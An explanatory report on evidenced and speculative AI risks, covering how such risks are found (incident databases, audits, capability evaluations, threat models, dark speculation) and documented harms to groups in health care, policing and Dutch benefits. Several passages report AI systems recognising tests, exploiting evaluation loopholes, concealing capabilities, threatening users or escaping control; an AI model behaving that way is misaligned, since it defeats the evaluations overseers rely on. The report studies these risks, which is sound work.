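# Speculative and Evidenced Risks of AI to Particular Groups and to Humanity

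## What makes a risk of AI evidenced or speculative, and who bears it?

The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) range from harm to particular groups, such as children, ethnic minorities or young workers, to human extinction. Some of these harms have already happened, while others have never been observed, and the case that they could happen rests on argument, expert judgement or laboratory tests.

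People have used image generators to make sexual images of children. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists such material, along with scams, bias and violations of privacy, among the AI risks with clear and established evidence of harm, a classification taken from an earlier international scientific review. Other harms are feared for humanity as a whole. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an organisation in San Francisco, issued a statement asking world leaders to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September, according to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject.

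These cases differ in who would suffer, children in one and everyone in the other, and in how good the evidence is. Neither of these determines the other. Some claims about risks to particular groups rest on little more than projection, and researchers have already observed some of the steps that could lead towards a global catastrophe.

### Risk and harm

A *risk* is the possibility of harm, judged by how likely the harm is, how severe it would be and who would bear it. Likelihood and severity are standard criteria. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes them from an international safety standard and also presents an older scheme by the engineers Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who broke risk into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Who bears the harm must be considered separately, because the same total harm can be spread thinly across a population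 or fall almost entirely on a few people. *Group harm* is harm that falls mainly on people who share a trait or position, such as race, sex, age, occupation or country.

Safety researchers often take a risk apart into three factors. The *hazard* is the source of harm, the *exposure* is whoever or whatever stands in its way, and the *vulnerability* is whatever makes them susceptible to it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) writes this as

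Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

where the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact. Driving is the paper's everyday example. A driver who slows down reduces the hazard, one who picks safer roads reduces the exposure, and one who wears a seatbelt reduces the vulnerability. An extended version divides the product by the ability to cope with or recover from an accident.

For the images of children, the hazard is a generator that can produce them and a person willing to use it. Any child whose photograph that person can obtain is exposed, and the victims' age makes them vulnerable. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists ethnicity, economic conditions and education among the attributes that can make people susceptible to harm from AI. Such differences in susceptibility are one way a system offered to everybody can hurt one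 group most.

The extinction case fits the formula less well. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, grants that the exposure is as large as it could be but asks what the hazard is. In one common scenario, someone uses AI to design a lethal virus. He points out that the direct hazard is the virus, and that its feasibility is a question for biologists. If it is feasible, people might eventually build it without AI, and AI would only have made that happen sooner.

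What Benthall is asking for is an estimate of *marginal risk*: the risk that AI adds to what people could already do or suffer without it. With severity held fixed, it is a subtraction:

marginal risk = P(harm with AI) − P(harm without AI)

The California report recommends that policymakers focus their reasoning on this difference, and uses the risks of search engines as one baseline. Researchers can estimate parts of the difference with an *uplift study*, in which some participants attempt a task with an AI system and others attempt it with, say, only the internet. Benthall's point implies that the marginal risk of the virus scenario is lower, but not zero, since an earlier date leaves less time to prepare vaccines and defences. His point does not apply to another scenario he discusses, in which AI systems come to dominate humanity of their own accord. That danger would not exist without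 AI, so the marginal risk is the whole risk.

A risk is also different from a harm that has occurred. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), a guidance note for climate scientists, defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences and advises against using the word for a consequence that is certain. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) makes a similar distinction for AI in *Name it to tame it*. It uses "AI incident" for an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and "AI hazard" for one in which it could have done so (a narrower use of "hazard" than the one above). An image that somebody has already made of a child is a harm, and it is evidence of the risk that the same will happen to other children.

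An *evidenced risk* is one whose harm has already occurred and been documented, with reason to think that AI caused it. A *speculative risk* may also be real, but nobody has observed its harm, and people infer it from argument, judgement or tests.

A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not end or permanently cripple humanity. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes the two by whether humanity can recover.

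Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide existential outcomes into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but have lost all real influence over their future. They then separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of never recovering. Let C be a given catastrophe, E any of the three existential outcomes, and Q the probability that humanity avoids all three if the catastrophe happens. Then

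P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

If the chance of catastrophe were 10% and the chance of then avoiding a permanent outcome were 95%, the first term would be 0.5%. These numbers are invented, since Sienicki and Sienicki put no figures into the equation. The second term covers a gradual slide into disempowerment without a disaster. The equation shows that an argument for a large P(C) is not enough to establish a large P(E). Anyone who predicts extinction must also explain why scattered populations in very different circumstances would all fail to survive.

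### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence about AI risk comes in roughly five kinds, ordered here from weakest to strongest by how close each comes to observed harm. This order is a rule of thumb, since a careful experiment can be stronger evidence than a badly reported incident.

A *conceptual argument* derives a danger from premises about how AI systems or institutions work. According to one well-known argument, a system pursuing almost any goal could do better with more resources and with nobody switching it off, so it might seek both without any hostility. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this as a conditional claim but add that it does not follow that every capable system must seek power. A conceptual argument can do little more than show that a danger is coherent and identify which premises need checking. Other evidence is needed to establish whether the premises hold for any real system and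 how probable the outcome is.

The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that arguments of this kind establish nothing. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his case, claims without testable hypotheses are closer to religion than to science, and the extinction story contradicts itself because it needs a machine able to destroy the world yet stupid enough to follow a rule blindly. The charge of contradiction is weak, since a system can be very good at reaching a goal even when its developers have specified the wrong one. The charge of untestability is harder to answer. Bareis and colleagues reach a similar view from the academic literature, concluding that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged more or less plausible. That is true of the outcome as a whole, but much less so of the separate steps towards it, several of which researchers can test.

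*Expert judgement* draws on knowledge that no dataset contains, and researchers can collect it before any harm occurs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a method in which experts give ratings, see how the group answered and rate again. Its 272 experts rated, among other things, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. An item counted as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers lay within one point of the median. This band is generous on a five-point scale, since with a median of 3 it includes every rating from 2 to 4. Even a tight consensus measures only agreement among the experts, and for an event that has never happened, nobody has a record of past forecasts to check their judgement against.

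The next kind of evidence is *behaviour or capability shown in tests*. A *capability evaluation* tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the science on behalf of some thirty governments and international bodies, reports that an AI agent (a system that acts with limited human oversight) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition. Such a result shows that the ability exists under test conditions, but not whether a system would use it unprompted or whether criminals could profit from it against defended targets. A test that finds no dangerous ability is weaker evidence than one that finds it, because testers may have failed to draw out an ability the system has.

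An *incident in the world* removes the doubt about artificial conditions, because the harm happened to real people despite whatever safeguards were in place. The OECD counts injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment, whether AI led to them directly or indirectly. Incidents can therefore include cases in which AI played a small part. A collection of incidents also cannot establish how common a harm is. The OECD's own incident monitor works from public sources, so it misses harm that victims keep to themselves. Bengio and colleagues say that the occurrence of harm from scams and from intimate images made without consent is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited.

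The strongest evidence is *a measured pattern with AI shown to be the cause*. It requires a count of the harm across a population and a comparison with what would have happened without AI. Employment illustrates the difficulty. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in certain exposed occupations, such as writing. An economic downturn could also make firms hire fewer beginners, so researchers need a comparison with similar workers little exposed to AI before they can attribute the fall to AI. If they succeed, they learn how large the harm is and who bears it, but not what the next generation of systems will do. Nobody can collect this kind of evidence for a harm that can happen only once, such as extinction.

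### The two questions combined

Crossing the two questions gives four cells.

| | Evidenced | Speculative |
|---|---|---|
| **A particular group** | Sexual images of children made with AI | Lasting mass unemployment among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI |
| **Humanity as a whole** | A precursor only: AI models that distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations | Human extinction after AI systems escape all human control |

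The entry for humanity under "evidenced" is that models can recognise when they are being tested. This does not in itself harm anybody, but it belongs in the table because developers rely on tests to find dangerous abilities before release. Bengio and colleagues report that the behaviour has become more common and could let such abilities go undetected. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for that. Sienicki and Sienicki treat observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations and existential outcomes as progressively further from direct evidence, and insist that each further step needs its own support.

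This report classifies mass unemployment as speculative. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) sorts AI risks into "observable" and "speculative" ones. It lists worker displacement as observable and documented, and gives its current impact as more than 300 million jobs "at risk". Jobs at risk have not yet been lost, so the figure is a projection, and it will remain one until researchers can count the jobs lost and trace the losses to AI. El Louadi's classification depends more on the subject of the risk than on the evidence for it, which is an easy mistake with a subject as familiar as unemployment.

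### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Good evidence that a harm occurs does not by itself show how likely it is. Economists use the word "risk" in a narrower sense than the one above, only for cases where the odds are known. A motor insurer cannot tell whether a given driver will crash this year, but it can use years of claims to make a good estimate of the share of similar drivers who will. When the possible outcomes are known but the odds are not, the situation is called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight. Spectators at a match between two unfamiliar amateur football teams know that each team will win, lose or draw, but have no record from which to work out the chances. Under *deep uncertainty*, neither the probabilities nor the full list of outcomes can be established. Parents who want to prepare a newborn for a career are in this position, since some of the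 jobs of thirty years from now do not exist yet.

There is evidence that the sexual images of children exist, but they are still partly a case of Knightian uncertainty, because without systematic data on prevalence nobody can estimate a child's chance of becoming a victim. Extinction through AI is a case of deep uncertainty. Bareis and colleagues hold that its possible futures cannot even be narrowed to a manageable number of scenarios. It can still be called a risk, since Reisinger and colleagues require only some account of how uncertain the matter is and why, not a number. They warn, though, that not every conceivable harm should be called a risk. For example, leaving the house could always end badly, but in normal times nobody would call it a risk that needs managing, whereas in a pandemic it may well be one.

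### Who ranks which risks first

Three camps rank these risks differently, and Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* describes each through one text. The first camp puts extinction first. Its text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people, with goals at odds with theirs) to wipe out humanity, and wants an international halt to AI development or strict limits on it. The second camp puts present harms first. Its text comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works with marginalised communities and defends their right to refuse harmful systems. El Louadi also belongs to this camp, and calls the extinction thesis an ideological distraction from the concentration of computing power in a few firms. The third camp thinks both dangers are overstated. Its text is Andreessen's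 manifesto, which argues that growth solves material problems and that the threat comes from stagnation and regulation.

Using one text to represent each camp simplifies it, and individuals don't always fit. Benthall, for example, finds the alarm about extinction irrational but still supports regulating AI. The camps disagree partly about values, since they differ on whether survival, justice or abundance should come first. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which of the five kinds of evidence should count. El Louadi argues that sixty years without a runaway, self-improving machine should lower the estimated probability of one, and Andreessen rejects claims that nobody can test. Anyone who puts preventing extinction first has to be willing to act on arguments and test results, because they want to prevent the incident that would settle the matter.

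## How are the risks of AI found?

Researchers find some risks of AI by recording what has already gone wrong, in incident databases and audits. They find others by working out what could go wrong, using capability evaluations, threat models and written scenarios. Catalogues gather the results of both. Every method has blind spots, and the methods share many of them, so combining them does not remove every blind spot.

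### Incident databases

Each entry in an incident database begins with a report, usually a news story or another public account, that an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. Editors decide whether the report qualifies, combine it with other reports of the same event and label it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs a tracker that classifies reported incidents by features including the type of risk, cause, severity, people affected and alleged developer. Researchers can use labels like these to find, for example, all the reported cases that harmed children.

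Incident databases often show how a harm came about, but not how common it is, since nobody counts how often people use the same systems safely. Ten reported accidents with self-driving taxis would be alarming after a thousand journeys but not after ten million. The databases also miss harms that victims cannot see. A woman who fails to get a job rarely learns that software ranked her low, and she cannot tell whether it ranks women low in general.

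### Audits

An audit can reveal a pattern of unequal outcomes between groups, because the auditor compares many decisions at once. Suppose that a bank's system approves 60% of loan applications from men and 45% from women. This gap alone does not prove that the system treats women unfairly, since the men who applied may have had higher incomes. The auditor can instead compare the share of reliable borrowers the system turned away in each group. But that requires knowing who would have repaid, and a bank never finds this out about the people it refused.

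Auditors can test a system by sending it pairs of loan applications that are identical except for one detail, such as a man's or a woman's name. If the system consistently prefers one version, that detail must be the cause. But because the applicants are fictitious, the test gives little information about how many real people are refused loans.

With either design, auditors find differences only between groups they thought to compare. An auditor who compares only sexes and races will not discover that a system fails people with a particular accent. Auditors also need access to the system or to records of its decisions, which the owner may refuse to give.

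### Catalogues of risks

The AI Risk Repository, which the MIT group compiles from the literature, catalogues 1,725 risks from 74 published classifications of AI risk (Slattery, *The AI risk repository*, 2026). Some sources, such as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), still give an older total of more than 1,600 risks from 65 classifications. The group added the other nine classifications on 4 December 2025 (McCarron, *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository*).

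The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes in full the two ways the compilers sort every entry. One of these, the *causal taxonomy*, classifies a risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system is deployed. Each question also has an "other" category for unclear cases. Fraud using a cloned voice, for example, has a human cause and is intentional, while dangerous advice given by mistake by a medical chatbot has an AI cause and is unintentional. Both occur after deployment.

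The *domain taxonomy* sorts the same entries by subject, into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Number of subdomains | Example of a subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Leaking or inferring sensitive information |
| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information |
| Malicious actors | 3 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
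| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 6 | Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones |

The categories overlap. Child sexual abuse material comes under discrimination and toxicity, but sexual images made to humiliate someone come under malicious actors. Human extinction has no heading of its own because the subdomains describe sources of danger, not how much harm they could cause.

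A developer can check the list of 24 subdomains for any she has not yet considered. The total of 1,725 entries can include the same danger more than once, because each entry comes from a particular document and several documents can describe it. A large number of entries under one heading means that many authors have written about the risk, not that it is likely or severe. Dangers that nobody has written about are missing.

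### Capability evaluations

To evaluate an AI system for dangerous capabilities, testers first choose one, such as the ability to break into computer networks. They write tasks that stand in for it, give the system instructions and tools, and let it attempt the tasks, often several times. They then score the system, for example by the share of tasks it completed, and compare the score with a human's or with a threshold set in advance.

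Uplift studies test how much a model helps people do harm. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND asked teams of researchers to play terrorists planning a biological attack. They reported in 2024 that access to a language model made little difference, though this finding applies only to the models of that time. The exercise covered only one kind of attack, so it cannot show whether the same teams would later have arrived at a deadlier weapon or found some other way to do great harm with the model. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues raise this question in *Dark Speculation* (2025).

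The choice of tasks is a weakness of the whole method. Carpenter and colleagues note that testers are limited by their own imagination, since they write the instructions, build the test environment and decide which hazards to look for. They add that open-ended testing may fail with a system that conceals what it can do. A test may also measure the wrong thing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a review by Ren and colleagues, which found that many benchmarks (standard tests) for the harmlessness of AI systems mainly reflected how capable a system was in general. A developer could therefore improve the "safety" score just by building a more capable model.

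### Threat modelling

A threat model sets out the steps by which an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. The analyst starts with an attacker or a failure, then considers what the system can do and what defences exist. Holden Karnofsky, whose example Carpenter and colleagues use, observes that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. An AI system could supply the missing expertise to people who already have the motive. They would still have to get materials and a laboratory, make the weapon and release it.

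Laying out the steps shows where defenders could intervene. Suppose an attack has four steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one, given success so far, which makes the chance of completing all four about 6%. If one step is getting into a laboratory and the authorities cut the chance of that to 10%, the overall chance falls to a little over 1%. For an attack with a nerve agent, Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a suspicious request to an AI system prompt security agencies to check laboratories for the necessary materials.

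An analyst can only model routes to harm that somebody has thought of. Shevlane and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it is difficult to anticipate every plausible route to an extreme harm. Carpenter and colleagues quote them and correct "difficult" to "impossible". If the estimates for the known routes are right, their sum is a minimum for the total risk, because other routes may exist. Threat modelling works well for an attack with a clear beginning and end, but less well for unfair treatment that builds up over thousands of routine decisions, or for a slow loss of human influence in which no single step looks like an attack.

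### Scenario writing and dark speculation

Scenario writers describe in detail how a possible future could unfold. Armed forces have long done this in war games, and several authors have published scenarios about advanced AI. Carpenter and colleagues consider these efforts too unsystematic. They propose *dark speculation*, in which one group writes detailed stories about catastrophes that have not occurred and a separate group estimates, as an insurer would, how likely and costly each catastrophe would be.

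One model for finding the risks of AI comes from American terrorism insurance. The US government gives insurers a hypothetical attack and asks how much they would have to pay. In one recent scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and the description specifies the street corner, the hour and the wind. Nothing like it has happened there, but an insurer that knows which buildings and workers it covers in the area can estimate its losses.

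For AI, the procedure would have six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurance firm, writes a story about a catastrophe. The story names the people and AI systems involved and gives the events in order.
2. The agency sends it to a community of underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers. They estimate the probability of the event over a given period, and the losses if it happens.
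3. Meanwhile the underwriters watch for real events and revise their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into an updated figure for the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figure.
6. It writes a new story, and the process repeats from the second step.

In each round, someone imagines and prices one more event that nobody had imagined before. Carpenter and colleagues want to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

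They support the proposal with a mathematical model, in which catastrophes arrive at random and each causes a sudden loss. Let λ be the expected number of catastrophes of one kind per year and ξ the average loss from each. The expected loss per year is λ × ξ. An analyst who does not speculate might still notice the danger by chance, with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate then differs from the speculators' estimate by

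(π − 1) × λ × ξ

which is negative whenever π is below 1. Suppose that underwriters expect one such catastrophe every hundred years, with losses of $50 billion, so that the expected loss is $500 million a year. If the other analyst has a 20% chance of noticing the danger, the average estimate will be $400 million too low by comparison. Carpenter and colleagues prove that this analyst also underestimates how widely losses could vary. They show that the advantage of speculation is largest in the early rounds if the other analyst improves over time, and that it makes sense to continue for as long as the expected benefit of another round exceeds its cost.

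These proofs cannot show that the speculators are right, because the formula compares the analyst with the speculators and not with the truth. The model assumes that underwriters' errors about losses cancel out on average, although there is no real catastrophe to check them against. It also treats catastrophes as independent, but Carpenter and colleagues concede that real attacks may come in clusters, for example after criminals discover a new weakness, and that damage to a power grid could spread to the financial system.

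They hope that separating the two groups will prevent panic, because sceptical underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability. This is plausible, but in the model it follows from the assumption that underwriters make smaller errors about more extreme events. The opposite could be true, since underwriters have the least experience with extreme events.

The terrorism precedent supports only half of the proposal, because the government asks insurers what the Atlanta bomb would cost but not how likely it is, which is harder to estimate. Insurers also count only the losses on their own policies, so a disaster in a poor district with little insured property would look small. A dark speculation exercise for AI would need a way to count uninsured losses, or it would underestimate the harm to some groups.

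Carpenter and colleagues also note that if the stories are published, criminals could learn from them, and a hostile AI system might avoid the behaviour people had prepared for and choose something they had not imagined. They therefore suggest keeping some of the scenarios private. They say the best way to find out whether the procedure is useful is to carry it out, which nobody has yet done in full for AI.

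### Do stories help people to think of more harms?

An experiment supports one part of the idea, that stories widen people's view of what could go wrong. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, recruited 45 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 15. Everybody attended a short tutorial, then described at least two good and two bad uses of a healthcare AI system. The systems included one that judges a person's mood from video of their face and one that monitors older people with dementia.

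The control group began the task straight after the tutorial. The second group first read two short stories about the system, one in which it helped someone and one in which it did harm. The third group discussed the stories for about 15 minutes with AI-simulated experts. In one story from the project, an app classifies a construction worker as being at high risk of diabetes because he takes few steps, and his doctor orders unnecessary tests without listening to what he says about his heavy physical work.

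Two annotators sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. Zhao and colleagues measured the spread with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers that fall under type i. Entropy is zero if every answer is of the same type, and with 17 types it reaches its maximum of about 4.09 when the answers are spread evenly.

| | Control | Stories only | Stories and discussion |
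|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm named | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Entropy | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |

An entropy of 2.33 corresponds to an even spread over five types of harm, and 3.70 to an even spread over 13. The participants who had stories did not name many more harms, but they named more varied ones. Three types (damage to health or well-being, loss of a service, and loss of privacy) made up 79% of the answers in the control group and 43% in the discussion group. Stories also drew attention to the treatment of social groups. Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating these groups, or treating their traits as fixed, accounted for 2 of the 62 harms in the control group and 12 in each of the other two groups, so reading was enough to produce this increase.

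The experiment was small, and the annotators agreed only moderately on how to classify the answers. Sessions lasted 45 to 55 minutes for the discussion group and 30 to 45 for the control group, and the extra time may explain part of the difference. The simulated experts may also have mentioned harms that participants then repeated.

Most importantly, a wider list of harms is not necessarily more accurate. Zhao and colleagues did not check whether the harms were likely to occur, and entropy would also have risen if participants had named far-fetched harms of different types. If most of the real harm from these systems came from lost privacy and bad medical advice, the control group's narrow list might describe it better. Stories can help people notice risks they would have overlooked, but somebody must then find out whether those risks are real.

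### How the record is skewed

Better methods cannot fully make up for evidence that never reaches researchers. Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence about AI risk is biased in several ways, and that anyone who relies on it alone will neglect certain problems. They use this to argue for rules that make developers produce more evidence, but the biases matter whether or not one supports such rules.

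Companies choose which findings about their AI systems to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, and users found that it occasionally became aggressive and even threatened them. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its causes, so outside researchers could not learn from it. A company can also withhold figures showing that its product makes more errors with one ethnic group, or the results of a test in which its model gave useful advice on building a weapon.

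Some harms are hard to measure. Casper and colleagues note that developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hateful statements about a group. The model may still associate its members with different words and ideas, which is much harder to find. A gradual loss of human control over important institutions would also be hard to measure, because it might consist of many small, reasonable decisions to rely on AI.

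Other harms have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth, in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say the earlier successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even a shuttle with a 28% chance of disaster on every launch would complete nine in a row about one time in twenty. The argument applies most obviously to a global catastrophe, but also to a hospital that buys a diagnostic system with a good record elsewhere and uses it on patients unlike those in that record.

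Researchers also know some populations much better than others. According to Casper and colleagues, English-speaking men, most of them White or Asian, dominate AI research. Western debates about fairness often focus on race and gender. In India, which has 22 official languages, caste, religion and language also matter, so an audit designed for the United States could miss the most important differences there. Limited experience could also distort estimates of a catastrophe. Experts used to well-equipped hospitals may underestimate how far an engineered disease would spread where such hospitals are rare.

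Finally, much of the research depends on the industry it examines. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also cite Abdalla and Abdalla, who found that a large majority of the computer science academics they examined had at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies, and who compare this with the tobacco industry's funding of research to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. Technology companies likewise have a motive to play down both discrimination and catastrophic risk, but that does not prove any particular finding false. Some companies may also gain from exaggerating a danger, because doing so makes their systems sound powerful.

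All of these biases can hide risks, but press attention can make a risk look larger than it is. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 incidents every year, and journalists report 2% of them in the first year and 4% in the second. A database built from news stories would gain 20 incidents and then 40, although harm had not increased. Journalists are also more likely to cover a strange failure by a famous chatbot than a benefits office that wrongly rejects claims. The two kinds of error do not cancel out, because they affect different harms. To find out whether a rise in reported incidents reflects a rise in harm, researchers have to compare it with figures that do not depend on the news, such as police records, hospital admissions or complaints to a regulator.

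## Which harms to particular groups are established?

AI has demonstrably harmed some groups. A widely used algorithm passed over seriously ill Black patients in the United States, and police have jailed innocent people after face recognition software misidentified them. People have also used image generators to make sexual pictures of real women and children. There is weaker evidence that anyone has been denied a job because the language models now used to rank applicants discriminated by race or sex. Economists disagree about whether AI explains a fall in the employment of young people in some occupations.

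A sceptic can object that there is little evidence that AI discriminates. The same few cases, some of them old, recur throughout the literature, and many newer findings come from tests on invented people. Even where there is a real gap between groups, software may not have caused it, and a human may not have decided more fairly.

How far the objection succeeds depends on whether harm occurred, whether anyone has measured it, whether AI caused it, and how widespread it is. Cause is usually the hardest to establish. To show that AI caused a *disparity* (a difference in outcomes between groups), researchers need either a comparison in which the software changes and the people stay the same, or a record of how the software led to the harm.

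### Health care

American hospitals and insurers offer extra help to patients with complex illnesses, and many use commercial software to decide who needs it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores that one such program had given to nearly 50,000 patients at a large hospital with the patients' medical records.

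The program did not use race. It predicted what each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that the sickest patients are the most expensive. But Black patients in the US often have poorer access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill White patients. In simplified form,

cost = illness × spending per unit of illness

If spending per unit of illness is 20% lower for one group, its members must be 25% sicker than other patients to get the same score (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). In practice, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients at the score at which patients were automatically selected for extra help.

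Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected for help. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. Both figures describe the make-up of the selected group, though people sometimes misread them as the proportion of all Black patients who get help. The slides in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias* present them this way, stating that 18% of the fast track was Black and that 47% would have been without the bias.

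The researchers also tested the cause of the disparity by training new models on the same patients and changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the models predicted cost, and 27% when they predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The choice of what to predict therefore caused much of the disparity, regardless of other inequalities in the hospital.

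The number of people affected is less certain. The same slides report that the program covered 70 million patients a year, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* puts the number of people subject to tools of this kind at more than 200 million. These figures count everyone the tools scored, and most of those people would not have qualified for help under any rule. The study also did not measure how much sicker the overlooked patients became.

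The case is old and does not show how today's medical software behaves. Omar and colleagues tested newer systems in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, giving nine language models 1,000 emergency cases and varying only the description of the patient, such as race, income or housing. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich. For some groups of gay, bisexual and transgender patients, they recommended mental health assessments about six times as often as doctors considered necessary. The descriptions caused these differences, but no real patient received this care.

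### Face recognition in policing

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women and for less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. These are the best-known figures on bias in face analysis, but they do not cover the software police use to identify suspects, which performs a different task.

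The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019. When judging whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and East Asian faces as for White ones. The best algorithms had much smaller gaps.

Accuracy has improved since then, but police do not always use the best software, and its settings matter. In December 2025 the British government published a test by the National Physical Laboratory of the program with which police searched a national database of custody photographs. The laboratory measured the *false positive identification rate*, the share of searches for people absent from the database that nevertheless return a match. At one setting the rates were:

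| Person searched for | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

In 1,000 such searches, the program would wrongly produce a match about 99 times for Black women and less than once for White people. Police could reduce the errors by requiring a closer resemblance for a match. According to *The Guardian*, they did so but then reversed the decision because the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. In 2023 the same laboratory had also found that the live cameras used by London's Metropolitan Police showed no significant difference between ethnic groups when set strictly enough.

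A false face recognition match leads to a wrongful arrest only if people act on it. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a blurred image from a shop camera to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft then picked him out of six photographs. The software was a cause of the arrest, since nothing else had connected Williams with the shop. But the police also treated a weak lead as an identification, and a judge approved the warrant. In 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to forbid arrests based on a face recognition result alone.

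In January 2025, *The Washington Post* counted at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the US. More cases have followed. *The New York Times* reported that New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 although he was eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. The true total could be much higher, because police often do not tell defendants that they used face recognition.

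Most of the people in the known cases are Black, but this does not by itself show that biased software was responsible. Three of the early cases come from Detroit, where nearly four in five residents are Black, so the pattern partly reflects where police used the technology and whose photographs they searched. The laboratory results make it likely that the software contributed, but they cannot show how much it did so in eight arrests made by different police forces using different programs.

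### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. A parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, often cited as an example of what an algorithm can do to a minority, the algorithm's role was limited to selecting applications for an official to check. From 2013, the tax authority used it to give each application a risk score and sent the highest-scoring ones for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says that the model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk, and that the official did not learn why a score was high. The Dutch data protection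 authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

Officials caused much of the harm without using the model. They stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that supplied the childminders. In 2014, for example, they did this to about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. They also treated missing signatures and small errors as signs of fraud, and refused to let many parents repay in instalments.

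The authorities' reading of the law made the debts very large. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €500 of her own contribution, she had to return all €10,000. The highest administrative court upheld this practice until 2019. If repayments had been proportionate to the missing contribution, the same model would still have exposed foreign parents to more checks, but many of them would have owed hundreds of euros instead of their whole benefit.

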